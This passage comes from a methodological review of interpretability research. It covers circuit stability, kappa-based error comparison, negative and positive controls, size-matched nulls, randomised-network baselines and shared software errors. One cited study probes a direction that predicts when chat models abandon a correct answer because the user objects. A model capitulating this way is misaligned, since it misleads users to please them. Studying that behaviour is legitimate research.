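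The reversal comes from the large random circuits. A random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so the program always returns the same claim. About 45% of the specifications have circuits that large. Any two of their random counterparts agree, even if one has 1,000 edges and the other 10,000. This adds many agreeing pairs to the overall comparison, most of which drop out when the comparison includes only equal-sized circuits. Discovered circuits of 1,000 and 2,000 edges touch fewer components, so they can still produce different claims.

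Mahale concludes that discovered circuits are more stable than random ones once the comparison is fair. The breakdown by size supports this only up to 200 edges. At 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits are more stable, and at the two largest sizes there is no disagreement among circuits of either kind. The average favours the discovered circuits because more than half of the equal-sized pairs consist of 10-edge circuits.

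Greater stability does not make the large random circuits better explanations. They produce a consistent claim because they are spread evenly over the whole model, regardless of what the model computes. A program that returned "the behaviour uses attention heads" for every circuit would have a flip rate of zero and pass Mahale's filability test at any tolerance. The test must therefore also require that the claim would have been different if the circuit had been wrong.

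### Interchangeable circuits

The most serious objection to Mahale's interpretation is that different circuits may be interchangeable parts of one mechanism, so two analysts who list different edges may still have found the same computation. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few edges in common worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. They suggest that each search returns one of many equivalent circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* presents circuits for a single task that differ in structure but are each faithful, sparse and complete.

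Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts, and that these circuits don't. Two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60.3% of prompts on average. Raw agreement is misleading, though, because two accurate circuits will agree on most prompts even if their errors are unrelated. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates, two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items. Mahale therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

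$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent errors. Kappa is 1 for identical verdicts and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of verdicts that one would have to copy from the other to produce their agreement. Mahale's average kappa was 0.015 overall and between 0.016 and 0.047 within each circuit size.

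This is good evidence that the circuits don't share errors, but much weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms, for reasons that depend on how accurate the circuits are.

A circuit that gets 51% of prompts right is near chance and has mostly failed to reproduce the behaviour. Its errors may depend on small, accidental differences in which edges it includes. If so, two such circuits would have a kappa near zero even if both contained parts of the same mechanism.

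Accurate circuits make few errors, so kappa depends on a handful of prompts. If two circuits each get 190 of 200 prompts right, kappa is −0.05 when they share no errors, 0.05 when they share one, and 0.16 when they share two. Mahale's highest average accuracy of 0.95 and highest average agreement of 0.92 would also give a kappa of 0.16 if used directly in the formula, but those figures are rounded, and the unrounded values could give anything from 0.01 to 0.28. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They also found that estimates near the floor or ceiling tend to be too low when there are few trials.

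Kappa can't be high if one circuit is much more accurate than the other. If two circuits have accuracies of 0.51 and 0.95, and the weaker one fails on every prompt that the stronger one fails on, they agree on 56% of prompts. Chance agreement would be 51%, so kappa is only 0.10 even though their errors overlap as much as possible. Most of Mahale's pairs differ in size, and size affects accuracy, so the overall average includes many pairs whose maximum possible kappa is low. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced this use of kappa for comparing neural networks with people, notes that kappa corrects for accuracy but isn't independent of it.

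Makou and colleagues' own data show that a low kappa establishes little. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits gave the same verdict on 78% to 93% of prompts, yet kappa was near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Read as a measure of similarity, these values would mean that circuits found on similar words were less alike than circuits found on different words, which would be strange. The difference might instead come from how the prompts were paired, because each draw had its own test set. Either way, these circuits performed well and transferred almost fully to other draws, even though their errors hardly coincided.

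The clearest example of interchangeable circuits is the pair of IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which have few edges in common but make no errors. Their observed and expected agreement are therefore both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero and can't be computed.

A circuit's errors are also better evidence of what it lacks than of what it contains. The full model rarely fails on IOI, so nearly every error arises because the search left out something useful or because ablating the rest of the model did some damage. Two circuits could contain the same mechanism but fail on different prompts because they leave out different supporting edges. Neither could replace the other for predicting individual errors, but both could still support the same account of how the model solves the task.

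Mahale's data therefore rule out the strongest version of the objection, in which any circuit in the grid could replace any other without changing its verdicts, but the circuits could still be partial descriptions of a single mechanism. A better test would compare the logit differences of accurate, equal-sized circuits prompt by prompt, which provides information on every prompt instead of only on the errors. A researcher could also take the edges found in only one of two circuits, add them to the other, and check whether they repair its failures.

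Mahale had also predicted that the claims would disagree more than the circuits' verdicts. Overall, disagreement was 73.2% between claims and 39.7% between verdicts, a gap of 33.4 percentage points that exceeded the registered threshold of 10. But the gap was below the threshold at six of the ten circuit sizes, including five where it was negative, so this result also depended on circuit size. Mahale reports both the overall and the per-size results and warns that the overall figure alone would mislead readers.

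### Why the seed had so little effect

Changing the random seed had almost no effect on Mahale's claims, which were short statements about a circuit's location and size. Méloux and colleagues compared lists of edges and found an average overlap of only 0.561 between circuits from bootstrap samples. Both results can hold because two 10-edge circuits in the late layers could have no edges in common and still produce the same statement.

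The studies also differed in what they varied besides the sample. Méloux and colleagues held every setting fixed and ran the search on 100 resampled datasets, so all the variation in that experiment came from the data. Mahale varied the seed alongside six other choices, in a grid where circuit size varied a thousandfold. If changing only the seed altered the claim in, say, 5% of pairs, the effect could matter to an analyst with a fixed procedure but would look negligible next to a total flip rate of 73%. Bootstrap samples may also have changed the data more than a new seed did, because each one leaves out many of the original prompts.

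Despite the small seed effect, an analyst who wants to name particular edges still needs the bootstrap, because the stability of a broad claim doesn't show how often those edges recur in new samples. Comparing the edges in those of Mahale's circuits that differ only in their seed would show whether the two studies really disagree.

### The planned replication

The results come from one small model and one task. Mahale thinks this limitation is the most likely to change the flip rate, but can't predict the direction, because a larger model has more places where a search could locate the behaviour. A planned replication on Pythia-160M has a grid of 924 cells and three seeds instead of five, and its registered plan includes criteria for a failure to replicate. When the paper appeared, Mahale had run neither this replication nor a test already designed for a second task.

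## Controls for errors that every specification shares

A multiverse analysis measures how much results differ between specifications, so it can't detect an error that every specification shares. Suppose the true effect of ablating a head is 0.9, but the results of 100 specifications average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The specification curve would be reassuringly flat, even though the average is too high by 0.3, or six standard deviations. This could happen if every specification applied the ablation after the output projection.

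In the equation for a single measurement, the shift of each specification has a part that all specifications share and a part of its own:

$$b_s = B + d_s$$

The spread of the results depends only on $d_s$, so to find $B$, a researcher needs a case where the right answer is known. In a negative control, the true effect should be zero, so any effect that appears is an error. A positive control has a real effect that a sound method should find. If ablating irrelevant heads lowers the score by 0.3, subtracting that from 1.2 gives the correct 0.9. The subtraction works only if $B$ is about the same for the control as for the head under test.

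### Matched controls

Ablating almost any component does some damage, so a natural negative control is to ablate other components of the same kind. Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small with the largest effects on a word-copying task and compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads. Huang also made another 1,000 sets by replacing each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word, in nats, and the range containing the middle 90% of the control sets.

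| Model | Selected heads | Random sets | Layer-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.412 | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.586 | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 random sets matched the selected heads. Layer matching was worth doing there because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer.

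The control sets needed no extra runs because Huang averaged single-head effects that were already available. However, no run ablated five heads together, so the comparison does not measure their joint effect.

Matched controls detect damage that any similar removal would cause. They would probably miss the projection mistake, because some output channels matter more than others, and removing the five most damaging blocks of channels would also do more damage than removing random blocks.

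A control is harder to interpret if it differs from the test in several ways. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in the residual stream that predicts when a chat model will give up a correct answer because the user objects. Removing this direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). As a negative control, they removed a direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B that had predicted switching too poorly to pass their validation test. The rate fell by 2.1 points, with an interval that included zero.

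They conclude that the intervention doesn't just disturb models generically. But the two effects differ by 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so they could easily be equal. The control also used a different model, so removing random directions from the 7-billion-parameter model would be a closer match.

### Held-out selection

Components selected for their large effects may owe part of those effects to luck, as may the best of many layers. Huang therefore chose the heads on 100 prompts and measured the effects above on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so luck had little influence.

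Testing on held-out prompts can't reveal an error that affects both halves of the split. All of Huang's prompts had the same four-word format, so the result should hold for new words but might not for a new format.

The split also has to keep related prompts together. Aamir and Bin Adil tested each question with several kinds of objection, so they held out whole questions. If they had split the conversations at random, the same question would have appeared on both sides, and a direction could have scored well by detecting hard questions.

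### Task specificity

Heads that affect copying more than random heads do might also affect everything else the model does. To check, Huang subtracted the selected heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets (*p* = 0.078). Intervening on the selected heads damaged addition about two-thirds as much as it damaged copying.

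Huang then repeated the analysis once with 500 prompts per task instead of 200, having committed to report the result whatever it was. The difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Extra prompts help less here than in an ordinary test because the selected heads are compared with other sets of heads, and adding prompts doesn't remove real differences between heads. The selected heads in GPT-2 small clearly matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to it. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats (*p* = 0.001).

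Addition is a weak comparison task because neither model can do it, so a lower log-probability there doesn't mean that the model lost an ability. Li and Subramani compared each task with five others, all of which their models performed above chance. Their EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks had a low specificity gap, which shows that a circuit can easily beat a matched control without being specific to its task.

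A specificity test detects general-purpose components, but its result depends on the comparison tasks. If two tasks share a mechanism, a test that compares them will make that mechanism look unspecific to either.

### Size-matched nulls

Huang's control sets match the selected heads in number and layer, but not in how far each ablation moves the residual stream. Removing a head with a large output disturbs the stream more, which might do more damage whatever the head computes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for the size of the disturbance in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image as a sequence.

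Mean ablation of a block with output $x$ and average output $\bar{x}$ amounts to adding $\bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. The size-matched null adds the same numbers, shuffled across channels. If the real disturbance is (3, −1, 0, 0), the null might add (0, 3, 0, −1). The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia define the content effect as the difference in damage between the real ablation and the null.

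The test used 50,000 images, with ten shuffles per block. Two image classifiers that use only attention served as comparisons. Damage and content effects are in percentage points of accuracy.

| | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from ablating one block | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
| Most by which a real ablation was worse than its null | 0.19 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Blocks with a significant content effect | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
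| Content effect relative to damage | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

Ablating one MambaVision block lowered performance by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block. A shuffled disturbance of the same size lowered it by 1.29 points. The block's high rank therefore reflects a large disturbance at a sensitive position, and isn't evidence about what the block computes. Without the size-matched control, researchers would ordinarily conclude that this block was the most important in the model.

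The content of MambaVision's blocks does matter. Single ablations did so little damage that any content effect had to be small, but relative to that damage, the effect was about as large as in Swin-T. The blocks matter much more together. Ablating all six attention blocks caused a 20.6-point drop, compared with 7.8 points for nulls that shuffled the blocks within each stage in the same way.

Shuffling can also make a disturbance harsher by moving large values into channels that are normally close to zero. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second null that leaves every value in its channel and flips the sign of about half of them. In MambaVision, it gave much the same results as shuffling. One shuffle is not enough, since the content effect of Swin-T's first block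 was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

### Randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks: repeat the analysis on copies of the network with random weights, which have learned nothing. If the trained network scores $T$, and $k$ of $R$ random networks score at least as high, then

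$$p = \frac{k + 1}{R + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach *p* = 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes, with 100 random networks in each experiment. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Random layers scramble the input but preserve much of its information, so a probe can read sentiment from them if the words convey it. The sentiment probes are therefore no evidence that training put this information in BERT's layers, though the layers may still contain it.

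The third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The control kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the activations after the random layers explained 38%. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly above this baseline, so its layers had improved the prediction.

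The rate of false findings differs between models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in single dimensions of randomly initialised models. It found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B but 11 in Mistral 7B, so a rate measured on one architecture may not apply to another.

Randomising the whole network is less useful as a control for ablation, because a random network can't do the task, so ablation has no behaviour to remove. Resetting a single block or using an early training checkpoint keeps more of the behaviour.

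Random networks also can't help a researcher choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to components A and B and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the output perfectly. Further interventions can tell them apart. Forcing A to 1 makes the network always output 1, but the circuit with only B still follows the input. Only the circuit with both components matches the network under every such intervention.

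### Models with a known mechanism

A positive control tests whether a method can find something known to be present. Aamir and Bin Adil used their method to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. The direction separated them perfectly in all eight models, so broken code doesn't explain why they found no usable capitulation direction in the smaller ones. But the objection is easy to detect because it appears in the prompt, so a method too weak to find a fainter direction would also pass this control.

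*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides harder tests with 86 small transformers with known circuits. To make most of them, Gupta and colleagues compiled a program into a transformer with Tracr, then trained a second, more realistic network to imitate it under patching. The training required that patching a circuit component change the second network's output just as it changes the compiled model's, and that patching any other component leave the output unchanged. Without the second requirement, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output.

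They compared discovery methods on 16 of these models by how well each separated circuit edges from the rest. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), which trains a mask to find a small part of the network that can do the task. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equal. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly.

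Even these circuits are not correct under every baseline. Under mean ablation, only circuit components affected the output, as intended, but under zero ablation other components did too. A method that uses zero ablation could therefore lose points for detecting real effects.

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the faithfulness score itself. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score gives the full model's answer less often on new prompts. (For Greater-Than, they counted correct answers instead.) The table gives the share of misranked pairs among circuits found by the same discovery method, with KL divergence as the metric.

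| Ablation used in the score | Ten InterpBench models | Four tasks in pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

In the pretrained models, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). In those cases, a multiverse analysis across the three metrics would have shown complete agreement on the wrong circuit.

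The gap was small in most of these comparisons. The preferred circuit was worse by 5 points or more in only 144 of them, and with 100 test prompts, some of the smaller gaps may be sampling error. The test of which circuit is better also uses resample ablation, which probably favours the resample score.

Geng and colleagues suggest that a circuit can score highly because it works well with the replacement activations. Restoring some of the original activations outside the circuits corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 misranked pairs. But they searched up to 50 combinations per pair, so the figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking.

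### From built models to trained ones

Geng and colleagues' results carry over only partly from built models to pretrained ones. In both, zero ablation was the least reliable baseline and resample ablation the most reliable, but error rates were 1.4 to 2.3 times as high in the pretrained models. An error rate measured on built models is therefore likely to be too low for pretrained ones.

The ranking of discovery methods on InterpBench may not hold for other models either. On InterpBench, ACDC did as well as EAP-IG and much better than plain edge attribution patching. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, ACDC recovered 13% of the heads in the published IOI circuit, while the other two methods each recovered 60%. This result comes from one task and one random seed, and the published circuit may not be exactly right, so it doesn't establish which method is best, but it does suggest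 that the best method depends on the model.

Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such small models should also fail on large ones. Plain attribution patching may be an exception because it relies on gradients, which they found to be very small in their models, possibly as a result of how they trained them. A method can therefore fail on a built model because of how the model was built, and success shows mainly that the method works under favourable conditions.

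A positive control in an ordinary trained model is a useful addition, with a behaviour whose requirements are clear. Kousar and Zia did this for code that freezes the input-dependent part of Mamba blocks. They applied it to a small Mamba language model that had to repeat a random sequence, which is impossible without using the context. Accuracy fell from 19% to zero, so the code can detect this kind of dependence.

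### Errors in shared software and scoring

Some errors come from tools that every specification and every control relies on. Aamir and Bin Adil list five such hazards, four of which could affect a whole grid:

- **Precision.** Running the model in a 16-bit number format instead of 32-bit changed 10% to 12% of the labels for how it responded to an objection.
- **Intervention software.** The library they used for interventions made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13% of its responses, even with no intervention. With ordinary software, the same weights did so in under 1%. The problem affected the ablated and unablated runs equally, so comparing them hides it.
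- **Outcome categories.** In Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain objections made the model switch to a wrong answer more often than emotional ones did. When they also counted withdrawn answers, the comparison pointed the other way, though no longer significantly.
- **Thresholds.** The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, while in 95% of shuffled datasets no head scored above 0.821. The real head still failed a threshold of 0.924, which assumed that shuffled scores follow a normal distribution.

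The first layer also served as a negative control that needed no extra runs. Its heads have barely begun to process the prompt, so they can't indicate whether the model is about to give in. Yet 57% of them passed their individual thresholds in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25% in the middle layers. The scan must therefore have been partly detecting the wording of the objections.

### The order of checks when compute is limited

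The checks that could invalidate every result should come first, especially since they are cheap:

1. Test the intervention code on a few prompts. Check that it changes only the intended numbers, that the output matches ordinary software when nothing is ablated, and that higher precision gives the same answers.
2. Run the whole procedure on one or two models with known circuits and on a well-understood behaviour in the model under study. If the claim rests on a probe, add 20 randomised networks.
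3. Split the prompts, keeping each template or question on one side, and choose the components on one half under a single default specification.
4. On the other half, compare them with random and layer-matched sets. This is nearly free if the researcher has already ablated every head. Huang's full analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on one Apple M5 processor.
5. Ablate the same components on several other tasks that the model can do.
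6. Run a size-matched null with about ten shuffles for each selected component.
7. Run the multiverse analysis, with matched controls in every specification.

If the claim fails at an early step, the researcher doesn't need to run the grid. Otherwise, it is worth using part of the remaining compute for the controls in the last step, even if the grid has to shrink. The worked grid for head H needed 60 ablation conditions. With the same compute, a researcher could draw 10 of those conditions at random and ablate H and five matched heads separately in each. Every run gives all three metrics, so this still covers 30 specifications. Five control heads are too few for a significance test, but they would reveal a shared shift as large as the effect itself, which the full grid without controls could not.
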